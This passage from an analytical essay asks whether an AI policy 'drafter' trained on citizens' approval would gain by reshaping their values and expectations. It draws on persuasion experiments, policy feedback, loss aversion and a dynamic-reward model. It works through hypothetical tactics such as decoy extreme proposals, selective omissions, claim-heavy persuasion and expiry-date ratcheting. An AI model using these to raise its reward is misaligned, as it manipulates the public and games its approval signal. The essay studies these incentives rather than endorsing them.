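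Suppose instead that the drafter has a fixed programme and earns reward only if the bus budget reaches €80 million. A citizen prefers €80 million to the present €50 million if her ideal budget is above €65 million, and she will still accept it if her ideal is exactly €65 million. The drafter therefore only has to move the middle group's ideal from €50 million to €65 million.

That is enough to pass the budget, but once spending reaches €80 million, a rival could then replace it by proposing €65 million, which would win 70 votes from the middle group and the citizens who want €20 million. If the drafter's reward depends on the budget staying in force, the drafter gains from raising the middle group's preferred spending all the way to €80 million, because no cut could then win a majority.

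Kunievsky finds a similar motive when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. Each may push opinion just far enough to one side that the other won't find it worth reversing. With the figures from the road example, that point is about 82% support, because moving opinion back to an even split would use up more than the 1 point the rival could gain. But if persuasion becomes easy enough, any majority is worth reversing, and in his long-run simulations opinion moves back towards an even split.

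### When shaping pays for itself

Even if a different public would be easier to please, the drawbacks of reshaping the current one may outweigh the benefits. The moralising toll message was worthwhile by the next vote. A less effective message could still be worthwhile if its effect lasted.

Let c be the approval that a message loses in its own round, compared with the best plain proposal. Let g be the approval it adds in the next round, and let r be the fraction of that gain that survives from each round to the next. After n later rounds, the total gain is

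g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If r is less than 1, this total approaches g/(1 − r) as the rounds go on. With an unlimited future, and with later approval counting as much as present approval, the message pays if

g/(1 − r) > c

For example, a message that loses 10 percentage points now and adds 3 in the next round has c = 0.10 and g = 0.03. The table gives the total gain in percentage points, which must exceed 10 to outweigh the initial loss.

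| Gain that survives each round | After 3 later rounds | After 4 | After 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (r = 1) | 9.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 | No limit |
| 80% (r = 0.8) | 7.3 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| 60% (r = 0.6) | 5.9 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

A message with a permanent effect makes up for its initial loss after four later rounds. If the effect keeps 80% of its strength from each round to the next, this takes five rounds, and if it keeps only 60%, the message never makes up the loss, however long the drafter stays in place. The break-even retention rate for this message is r = 0.7 per round. Whether real changes of mind last that well is an empirical question.

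Discounting makes the test harder to pass. If training multiplies the value of approval by a factor γ for each round of delay, the test becomes γg/(1 − γr) > c. With r = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the long-run gain falls from 15 points to about 9.6, and the message no longer passes. With γ = 0, as in fully myopic training, the left side is zero.

The rule covers one message. If a drafter repeats the message every round and the effects are additive, the same condition determines whether each repetition is worthwhile. But support can't rise above 100%, so g has to shrink eventually.

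The cost c depends on what the drafter could have won by pleasing people, so it is lowest when no proposal would please them. The opening objection is much weaker in that case. When a public has many unmet wants, a drafter that spends a round on persuasion gives up an easy win. But in the city that is content with its €50 million bus budget, every proposed change fails anyway. A drafter rewarded for each proposal that passes loses nothing there by filling a doomed proposal with persuasive material, so c is zero and any later gain is a net gain.

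### Rewards from a person who changes

The break-even rule assumes a particular pattern of gains and losses. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a more general account. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function that scores what happens. The paper replaces the fixed function with a family of them and calls the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

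⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in, and R_θ is the reward function for cognitive state θ. The transition rule T gives the probabilities of the next situation and cognitive state, so the system's actions can change how the person scores later actions.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's judgments, including beliefs, moods and values. The model is therefore broader than preference shaping, and correcting someone's false belief could count as changing their reward function. Carroll and colleagues wrote the model for one person but suggest that the changing reward function could also represent a group's combined preferences, as it would for an AI that drafts policy for the public.

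Someone has to choose which of the person's reward functions to use for scoring. Under the "real-time reward" objective, each round's score comes from the person as she is in that round:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1

In the paper's notation, H counts all the rounds, including the present one. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. So does a drafter rewarded for its total approval across successive votes. Other objectives would give more weight to the person's earlier or later judgments, and philosophers disagree about which judgments should count.

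In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes them and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at +100. The original Bob scores each round of doing nothing at +10.

| Number of rounds | Total from doing nothing | Total from showing conspiracy theories every round |
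|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

From three rounds onwards, the best strategy under real-time reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Yet the original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy material, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist. The same numbers can describe a fitness app that nudges a tired woman to exercise, which she resents at first and then appreciates. The arithmetic establishes the incentive in both cases but doesn't determine whether the change is bad.

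The paper's first theorem generalises the result. It covers cases with two reward functions, the person's initial one, θ₀, and a changed one, θ₁. The system can reach a situation in which a certain action switches her from θ₀ to θ₁, and nothing can switch her back. Let s₀ be the starting situation and s₁ the situation just after the switch. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per round, over an unlimited future, that strategy π earns from situation s and reward function θ. Suppose some strategy π satisfies

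r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for some positive ε, where the maximum covers every strategy π₀ that never makes the switch. Then, for any long enough horizon, every optimal strategy changes the person.

If a person would give the system a higher average score after being changed than the best it can get from her as she is, a patient enough system does best by changing her. The proof works because the system loses only a limited amount of reward while changing her, and the extra reward afterward keeps accumulating. Suppose a drafter wins 70 votes a round from a divided public and could win 100 from a uniform one. If making the public uniform takes five rounds at only 20 votes each, the drafter loses 250 votes. It then gains 30 votes a round and comes out ahead after nine more rounds.

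The theorem assumes that a more rewarding public exists and that the system can reach it, so it can't be used to persuade someone who doubts that. The bus budget and the cooking game address that doubt better. The theorem also requires a finite set of situations and actions whose effects are certain, and it doesn't give a general figure for how long the time horizon must be.

The theorem's most important restriction is that the change must be permanent. If the public drifts back to its old views, shaping it can yield less reward than pleasing it, however long the horizon, as with the message that kept only 60% of its effect. But in the conspiracy example, influence yields more reward even though Bob returns to his old self as soon as the system does nothing, which puts the example outside the theorem. Once Bob has changed, the action that keeps him that way is also the one he scores at +100.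 A drafter would be in a similar position if citizens came to enjoy the messages that maintained their new views.

Planning further ahead can also make influence the worse strategy if the rewards of influence shrink over time. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two rounds and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving her alone earns 1 point a round. Influence is the better strategy only for horizons of 6 to 15 rounds.

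## Changing what citizens value, by argument and by enacted policy

A drafter could change citizens' minds by arguing with them, or by getting a policy enacted and waiting for them to come to support it. Its incentive to do so depends on how much future approval it can gain and how much of that gain remains at the next vote. Researchers have measured both in ordinary politics and, more recently, with AI chatbots.

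Nearly all of the measurements concern support for particular policies, which can rise or fall while people's values stay the same.

### Hints and open arguments

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

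Eight weeks of hints moved people's views towards the chatbot's side by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). Velez and colleagues estimate that in a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hints would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the conversation by 21 percentage points.

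The hints were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers chose a subject that touches on jobs and money and added economics news and conversation starters after five weeks. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because Velez and colleagues estimated that it was still only 0.068 among people who did see the argument. The hints were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

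The effects may also have faded quickly. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the last week. The researchers caution that these groups depended on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

Users who received hints were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A drafter that slipped remarks about car ownership into a proposal on school meals would risk the same reaction for very little gain.

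A determined company could probably do better than this, because the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and hadn't trained the model to persuade. But they had also picked an issue on which few Americans hold firm views, which may have made opinions easier to change.

### Why AI arguments persuade

Several teams have studied open persuasion more closely. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o raised agreement with the position it argued for by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6 points for a 200-word message from the same model.

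The researchers then tried to make the models more persuasive. They trained a model to predict how far each reply would change the person's mind, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for open-source models, but less than 1 point for the leading commercial models. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers also tested eight instructions, including telling stories and appealing to people's morals, and found that the most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence.

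The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Choosing replies by their predicted effect on opinion resembles training on an approval reward, so a drafter trained on votes might also learn to make many claims with little regard for whether they are true.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers later coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this made no significant difference to how persuasive they were.

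The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of its writing. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with these limits and about 37 without them. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

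This kind of persuasion probably changes mainly beliefs. A voter who reads 37 claims about tolls may come to support a toll without changing her values.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 tried to make some participants more confident in their political views and others less confident. It lowered confidence for up to 21 days, but the experiment found no evidence that it raised confidence. If this holds more widely, an AI that proposes policy could use argument to weaken its opponents' views more easily than to strengthen its supporters' commitment.

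### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot praised social media to people paid to discuss it, and 60% of the effect of its praise remained after three weeks.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants five to ten months later, with a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

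They also compared AI with professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

These figures measure the effect that remains after a single conversation. A drafter would address the same public in every round and could repeat its arguments, which might build up a larger effect. The weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no clear sign of this.

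### A proposal on a ballot

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A drafter wouldn't have to pay for that attention, because everyone who votes has to decide on its proposal. This gives it an advantage over the chatbot that waited for someone to mention the economy.

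But voters may spend very little time on the proposal. The conversations in the contest with human experts lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were volunteers in a paid study. A printed proposal is more like the 200-word message, which had a 6-point effect, and it can only persuade people who read it.

A drafter would be more persuasive if the city also gave it a chatbot to answer questions about each proposal. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared how chatbot conversations and short campaign videos affected support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The videos raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the conversations by 20.3, measured immediately afterwards. The effect of the conversations ranged from 18.8 points with Grok 4 to 22.4 with Claude Sonnet 4, so an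 outer loop could select for persuasiveness.

In all of these experiments, nobody argued for the other side. A real drafter would face opposing arguments from parties, newspapers and perhaps rival AI systems, and the history of political campaigns suggests that such opposition matters a great deal.

In *Politicians Don't Pander*, Jacobs and Shapiro (2000) concluded that American politicians in the 1990s mostly used polls to find the words that would sell policies they had already chosen, a practice they called "crafted talk". A drafter with a fixed programme would have the same motive.

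Crafted talk often failed to win public support. Support for President Clinton's health care plan fell by about 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer, as opponents attacked it and the press covered the fight. Jacobs and Shapiro argue that crafted talk works better against a major new policy than for it, because opponents only have to make people uncertain and anxious. An AI that keeps proposing changes would usually have the harder task. Jacobs and Shapiro also argue that leaders can sometimes change how people see a specific proposal, but that people's values and long-term preferences resist short-term manipulation.

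Politicians may do better by simply announcing where they stand. In Broockman and Butler (2017), *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, eight Democratic legislators in one Midwestern state sent constituents official letters stating a position the recipient didn't already share. In the first experiment, about a week later, people who were sent a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator than people who weren't.

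In the second experiment, some letters justified the legislator's position briefly and others argued for it at length. The brief letters moved opinion by about 4 points on a 100-point scale compared with a letter that took no position, and the longer letters did no better. Constituents who had disagreed with the position didn't think less of their legislator for taking it, and the data rule out an average drop in approval of more than about 3 points out of 100.

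This seems at odds with the AI experiments, in which persuasion increased with the number of claims. Broockman and Butler acknowledge that people who get a letter at home may not bother to read the arguments. They also think voters often defer to a politician's judgement. Whether voters would defer to an AI system is unknown, though one whose earlier policies had turned out well might earn some of the same trust.

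### Living under a policy

A drafter's proposals can also change minds once enacted, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. A policy can give people a stake in keeping it, as a pension does, and it can change what they consider normal or desirable.

Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, used six surveys to follow opinion on a charge for driving into or out of the inner city. Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. After the election, the Green Party demanded a trial of the charge in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, so the city held one despite public opposition. The trial ran from January to July 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%. A referendum followed in September, and the charge became permanent the next year.

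| Survey | Would vote yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% |
| 2005, shortly before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge returned | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |

In the referendum, 53% voted to keep the charge. By 2013 the parties that had opposed the charge had agreed to raise it substantially and add a toll on a bypass. The first policy had made a stricter one easier to adopt, though politicians made that later decision without a referendum.

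Eliasson found that changes in people's beliefs about whether the charge worked explain only a small part of the rise in support. Beliefs about its effect on congestion improved a little in 2006 and had returned to roughly their 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. It also rose from 15% to 53% among drivers who paid often, so self-interest doesn't explain much of the rise either.

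A change in the fallback can't explain the rise on its own. Every survey asked people to choose between the charge and no charge. In the setter model, a voter whose ideal stays the same will make the same choice between those two whichever is in force.

Eliasson suggests that people judge an unfamiliar policy by linking it to something they already have strong views on. The name "road toll" brings to mind taxes and restrictions, while "environmental charge" brings to mind protecting nature, and about 90% of residents wanted the government to spend much more on that. On this account, people in Stockholm kept their values but began judging the charge by a different one. A drafter that names its policies would have some influence over which value people apply. Eliasson also mentions that people tend to resist losing what they already have, which is a matter of expectations.

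Many residents seem to have forgotten that they changed their minds. In 2006, 29% of voters said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When a 2007 survey asked about 2006 again, only 13% said so, although the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 percentage points.

The evidence is imperfect because the surveys covered slightly different areas and press coverage changed along with the policy, from 3% positive articles before the trial to 42% afterwards. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the trial. But surveys in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no congestion charge, found attitudes much like those in Stockholm before 2006, which suggests that experience of the charge changed attitudes there.

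The greater difficulty for a drafter is that Stockholm held its trial before its vote. The campaign group Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* contrasts this with Edinburgh, where residents voted on a charge before it took effect and a clear majority rejected it. A drafter that needs citizens' consent would be in Edinburgh's position, and with support at 34% it could not have enacted the Stockholm charge, which later won people over.

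Stockholm is also an unusually strong case. Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, reviewed 65 published studies with 578 estimates, and most of the estimates he could check were not statistically significant. He could convert 94 of the estimates to a common scale, and in these a difference of one standard deviation in the policy went with an average difference of 0.13 standard deviations in the outcome. The true average may be lower, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Stubager's result for Britain's Conservative governments therefore doesn't look unusual.

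Policies had larger effects on whether people took part in politics than on their general political attitudes. For example, Larsen cites research showing that the G.I. Bill, which gave American veterans education and other benefits, increased political participation among poorer groups. A drafter may therefore find it easier to change who votes than what voters want. Larsen also notes that most of the studies compared people at a single point in time, so they can't show whether support for a policy grows or fades over time.

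### Wanting less after getting more

Even people who like a policy may not want more of it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that an informed public adjusts its demands to what the government has just done. Fewer people want more spending after it rises, and more people want it after it falls. The Monkey Cage's *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010), a post on a political science blog, offered this as a possible reason for a rightward shift in American opinion at the time.

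*Degrees of Democracy* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2010) places citizens along a line by how much of a policy they want, much as in the setter model. A citizen asks for more or less of the policy depending on the gap between her ideal and the current policy. People don't need to follow politics closely to react this way. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien found that newspapers and television give a good signal of where spending is heading, and that the public as a whole responds to it.

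This pattern can cancel out the effect of a real change in values. Suppose citizens would ideally spend €50 million a year on buses and the city spends €40 million. They approve a proposal for €58 million because it is closer to their ideal than current spending is. They enjoy the better service so much that their ideal rises to €54 million. Their values have moved in the drafter's direction, but the city now spends €4 million more than they want, so they would reject another increase.

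The Stockholm figures don't contradict this. Those surveys asked whether to have a charge at all, whereas research on the thermostat measures whether people want more or less of a policy than they have now.

A drafter that earns a point for each proposal that passes could exploit citizens' thermostatic response without changing anyone's values. If citizens want a toll of €4 and none exists, they would approve a toll of €7, then a cut to €2, then a rise to €5, because each change brings the toll closer to €4.

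Opinion doesn't work like a thermostat on every subject. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) identify a group of "cultural shift" issues, on which society's values change and opinion follows a long-term trend. A drafter that could start or speed up such a trend would benefit for a long time, but nothing in the persuasion experiments suggests that a few messages could do so.

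### What would repay its cost

Under the break-even rule, a message is worth sending if it gains more approval across all later rounds than it loses in the current one. How much it gains depends on how often the public votes. Suppose a city votes once a year on some aspect of road charges, and before one vote every voter has a conversation like those in the contest with human experts. About ten months later, 1.9 points of the effect remain, roughly a seventh of the original. If a seventh of the remainder survived each further year, the later gains would add up to about 2.2 points. The conversations would be worthwhile for the drafter only if they reduced approval in the current vote by less than that.

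With monthly votes, the effect has less time to fade. The 9-point effect of talking to GPT-4o would shrink to about 3.6 points after a month. If 40% of the gain survived each month after that, the total over ten votes would be 6 points. But that rate would leave almost nothing after ten months, and the longer study found that about a seventh of the effect remained. If the effect instead fell to 40% in the first month and then declined steadily to a seventh by the tenth, the total would be about 23 points. These estimates combine two studies with different models and issues, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the small part of the effect that lasts could be worth more to a drafter than the rest.

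These are points on a scale of agreement, and votes may move further. In the basic income experiment, a shift of about 12% of the scale accompanied a change of 21 percentage points in the vote. But few citizens would sit through such a conversation. If one in ten did, the 23 points would become 2.3. The gain also helps only with later proposals on the same subject, and the experiments had no opponents to undo it.

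Some arguments help the current proposal pass and so raise approval immediately. Even a drafter trained only on the current vote would have reason to use them, and any effect that carries over to later votes is an added benefit.

Covert hints don't seem worthwhile, since they gained about 1 point in eight weeks and annoyed some users. Simply announcing a position could be worthwhile if citizens deferred to the drafter as they do to legislators, because legislators lost no measurable approval by doing it. But Broockman and Butler measured opinion only about a week after the letters arrived, so nobody knows how much of any gain from announcing a position would last until another vote.

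Enacted policy has the largest potential return. Support for Stockholm's congestion charge was 43% in 2004, before the dispute reduced it, and was 10 points above that level in 2006 and 22 points above it in 2007. If the charge caused the whole rise, a drafter that gave up 30 points of approval to get it adopted would have recovered the loss by the second annual vote on the subject, since the two gains total 32 points. The gain also showed no sign of fading by 2011. Most policies will raise support much less, and a drafter can benefit only from those that citizens approve. It might overcome this limit by proposing a short trial with a vote at the end, since opponents would give up less by accepting a trial than by accepting a permanent policy.

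## Changing what citizens expect

A citizen's expectations include what she thinks will happen if the city votes no and what she considers a normal toll. They also include things she once did without but now counts on, such as a quick drive to work.

In the setter model, citizens compare a proposal with the fallback, which is what they expect to happen after a no vote. Suppose a citizen's ideal toll is €1. She rejects a €4 toll if she thinks the road will otherwise stay free, because a free road is closer to her ideal. If she thinks a no vote will lead to a €6 toll next year, she accepts €4. A drafter could create that belief by answering every rejection with a harsher proposal. But citizens can veto the harsher proposal too, so the threat works only on people who expect their neighbours to give in. A drafter could also misstate the legal fallback, but newspapers can check that claim.

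### Gains and losses

Economists call what a citizen regards as normal, or has come to count on, her reference point. People whose judgement is reference-dependent rate an outcome by how far it lies above or below what they expected. Most also show loss aversion, meaning a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weigh about 1.96 times as much as gains on average.

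Suppose a €4 toll would clear the traffic and save a driver time that she values at €5 a trip, and that she counts losses double. Her vote depends on what she was expecting:

| | She expects a slow, free road | She expects a fast road with a €6 toll |
|---|---|---|
| The toll passes | 5 − (2 × 4) = −3 | +2 |
| The toll fails, and the road stays slow and free | 0 | 6 − (2 × 5) = −4 |
| Her vote | No | Yes |

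The proposal, the fallback and her values are the same in both columns. In the second column, she already counts the faster trip as hers, so a no vote feels like losing it, and €4 looks like a discount.

Without loss aversion she would vote yes in both cases, because the time is worth more than the toll. Her expectations change her vote only if losses weigh more than 1.25 times as much as gains. Earlier meta-analyses listed by Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) estimated this ratio at 1.31 for financial lotteries and 1.49 to 1.73 for choices between consumer brands, so the lowest estimate is only slightly above 1.25. People may also weigh losses differently when voting on a toll than when choosing a lottery.

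A field experiment in Mali suggests that low expectations protect people in office. Gottlieb (2012), in *Does raising voter expectations improve accountability?*, argued that villagers tolerated poor local government because they underestimated what it could do. A civic education course in 64 randomly chosen municipalities taught people what their local government was responsible for and how much money it had, while another 31 municipalities got no course. In survey experiments with 5,560 people, those from villages with the course were more likely to vote against a hypothetical politician who performed poorly, and such a politician would have had to pay more to buy their votes. There was some evidence that politicians in municipalities with the course responded by becoming less transparent and holding fewer public meetings.

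The course worked by correcting beliefs. A drafter that writes the official explanation of its own proposals could make beliefs less accurate by leaving out what else the money could buy.

### Fear, then relief

An incumbent can also lower expectations by frightening people. Grillo and Prato (2021), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, model a leader who gains support by attacking democratic norms that most citizens value. The model has four steps:

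1. The leader either respects the norms or challenges them, for instance by threatening a court.
2. Citizens see what he has done and form a reference point, which is the outcome they now expect.
3. If he made a challenge, he decides how far to take it, from a partial retreat to full escalation.
4. Citizens compare the result with their reference point and decide whether to support him.

A citizen's overall verdict is

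v = u + η(u − ū)

where u is her benefit from what the leader did, ū is the benefit she expected after step 2, and η is the weight she gives to the surprise. She supports him if v is at least zero.

Let full escalation have severity 1 and a partial retreat severity δ, and let d₁ be the severity citizens expect once they have seen the challenge. A leader who retreats ends up more popular than if he had never made the challenge when

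η(d₁ − δ) > δ

The left side is the relief and the right side is the damage. If a retreat still does a fifth of the full damage, citizens expected 0.7, and η is 0.5, then the relief is 0.25 and the damage is 0.2, so the leader gains supporters despite making most people worse off.

If η is below δ/(2 − δ), or about 0.11 in this example, every leader who makes a challenge escalates fully. Citizens expect that, so nobody feels relieved. Above the threshold, some leaders make a challenge in order to retreat from it. Even leaders who would rather keep the norms can do this if citizens are unsure enough about what their leader wants and surprise matters enough to them.

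Grillo and Prato's cases fit the pattern loosely. Boris Johnson's net approval fell from −7% in late July 2019 to −18% in mid-September, after he suspended Parliament. He then accepted the Supreme Court's ruling that the suspension was unlawful, and his rating rose to +2% by the end of October. But the court had forced him to retreat, and Brexit dominated those months. In Poland, the governing party dropped a near-total abortion ban after mass protests, and its support recovered from 35% to 38%, short of the 40% it had in the summer.

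There is a catch in carrying the model over to a drafter. Grillo and Prato's citizens judge a leader against a fixed bar. In a referendum, citizens choose between a proposal and a fallback, and they measure both from the same reference point. With the formula above, the surprise then cancels out:

v(yes) − v(no) = (1 + η)(u(yes) − u(no))

Lower expectations can't change the sign of that difference, so they can change a vote only if losses weigh more than gains, as they did for the driver, or if people vote to show whether they are content with the drafter.

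### Giving up a vote

If some voters do judge proposals in one of those ways, a drafter could propose a €12 toll, lose the vote badly, and return with a €4 toll. The rejected toll never takes effect, so it does citizens no direct harm. The temptation is greatest in this case in Grillo and Prato's model, where all leaders make a challenge if they can take it back completely, and most then back down. But a leader can often carry out a threat alone, whereas a drafter needs a majority, so a €12 toll that nobody expects to pass should frighten few people.

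The break-even rule compares the drafter's initial loss with the later gains. If a plain proposal would have won 60% and the €12 toll wins 15%, the drafter gives up 45 percentage points. Suppose the contrast adds 10 points to the next proposal, and 80% of the gain carries over from each round to the next. The later gains approach 50 points in total and exceed the loss after 11 more rounds. If 60% carries over, the gains approach only 25 points and never make up the loss.

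If the drafter instead earns one point for each proposal that passes, it loses no reward by proposing something unpopular in a round it would have lost anyway, as with the bus budget. A drafter whose €4 toll was heading for 48% support could propose the €12 toll first. If that raised support for the €4 toll by even 3 percentage points, the €4 toll would pass in the next round and earn the drafter a point.

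The drafter may be able to change expectations without giving up a vote. In survey experiments in the United States, adding an extreme policy to the options made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist and raised support for it. The researchers found no sign that people's own positions had moved, so the change was almost entirely in their expectations. A drafter could try the same thing by mentioning in its explanatory text that planners had considered €12.

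Official standing may also make a position seem normal. Valentim (2021) compared radical-right parties that narrowly entered parliament with others that narrowly missed the threshold. Of every ten people who had voted for such a party, four or five more were willing to tell an interviewer so if it had entered parliament. Bolet and Foos note in *Media platforming and the normalisation of extreme right views* that beliefs about what other people think can change behaviour even if personal attitudes stay the same.

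However, Valentim's result is about what people admit to, and a referendum ballot is secret. An approval reward computed from interviews or public comments would therefore be much more susceptible to this kind of change than one computed from votes.

### Small steps

Each policy that passes becomes the fallback for the next vote. In the simplest setter model, a drafter can't use this to lead citizens by small steps to a policy they would have rejected as a single change. If a citizen's ideal toll is €4, small rises from zero stop at €4, whereas a single jump could have reached €8.

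Expectations change this. Go back to the driver who values the faster trip at €5 and counts losses double. If she is used to a slow, free road, she will accept a toll of at most €2.50. Suppose the toll passes at that level, but the law expires after a year, so that a no vote on renewal brings back the slow, free road. By then she counts on the fast trip, and losing it weighs 10. The most she will accept rises at every renewal:

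| Vote | What she is used to | Highest toll she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| First | Slow road, no toll | €2.50 |
| Second | Fast road, €2.50 | €6.25 |
| Third | Fast road, €6.25 | €8.13 |
| Fourth | Fast road, €8.13 | €9.06 |

The toll can gradually rise towards €10, which is twice what the time was ever worth to her and four times what she would have accepted at the start.

She accepts each increase because the existing toll expires, and voting no would mean losing the fast road. If that toll stayed in force after a no vote, she would keep the road either way and reject every increase. The expiry date therefore gives the drafter a threat at each renewal, although people often recommend expiry dates as a safeguard because they force a fresh decision. The example assumes that she gets used to each toll within a year and that nobody offers her the same road for less.

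Steps can also succeed because each one is too small to fight over. *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of a ban on .50-caliber rifles. Someone who votes based on that issue can look a bit extremist to neighbours who don't expect the ban to lead to broader laws. But those neighbours may be bad at predicting whether it will. Clayton, a political scientist, suggests that leaders may get away with undermining democracy because citizens are bad at anticipating power grabs.

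In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) directly tested how 4,234 Americans respond to a sequence of political actions. Each participant read about an imaginary governor who shared their party and policy views and took six actions, three months apart. In most groups, all six actions were undemocratic, ranging from barring election officials from taking outside donations to proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission. After each action, participants said whether they would vote to remove the governor.

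When the governor started with the mildest act, 30% voted to remove him immediately, compared with 52% when he started with the most severe. By the sixth act, 18% to 19% had stood by him throughout, whichever sequence they saw. Starting with small steps therefore delayed the punishment but did not prevent it. The delay still benefits a drafter, which collects its reward in every round before the public turns against it.

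### Resentment and learning

Yeung's experiment is also evidence against opening with something outrageous. People who saw the severe acts first were 81% more likely to vote for removal in any given period than people whose governor had merely made controversial decisions. Those who saw the mild acts first were 37% more likely to do so than the same comparison group. Grillo and Prato's logic suggests that the later, milder acts should have come as a relief.

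The study isn't a clean test of their model, and Yeung didn't design it as one. The governor never backed down, since each milder act was a new offence. The main measure stopped at a person's first vote for removal, so it couldn't detect later forgiveness. But the study does show how a proposer can lose people's support before they feel any relief.

*The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens’ Preferences* reports experiments with 2,006 Americans and 1,999 Israelis, in which political candidates who took extreme positions or spoke in a dogmatic style lost 16 percentage points of support on average. People also penalised candidates from their own party. If an AI drafter's next proposal suffered the same penalty, a 10-point gain from contrast would become a 6-point loss. The penalty might be smaller for a drafter that citizens can't replace, because citizens who rejected a good proposal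 out of resentment would also hurt themselves.

An extreme argument for an idea can also discredit the whole idea. *The psychology of paradoxical thinking* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which absurdly favourable messages about prostitution made people view it less favourably. A drafter that argued for a €12 toll in absurdly favourable terms might make the €4 toll harder to pass. It might do better to propose something ridiculous in the opposite direction, such as paying people to drive into town.

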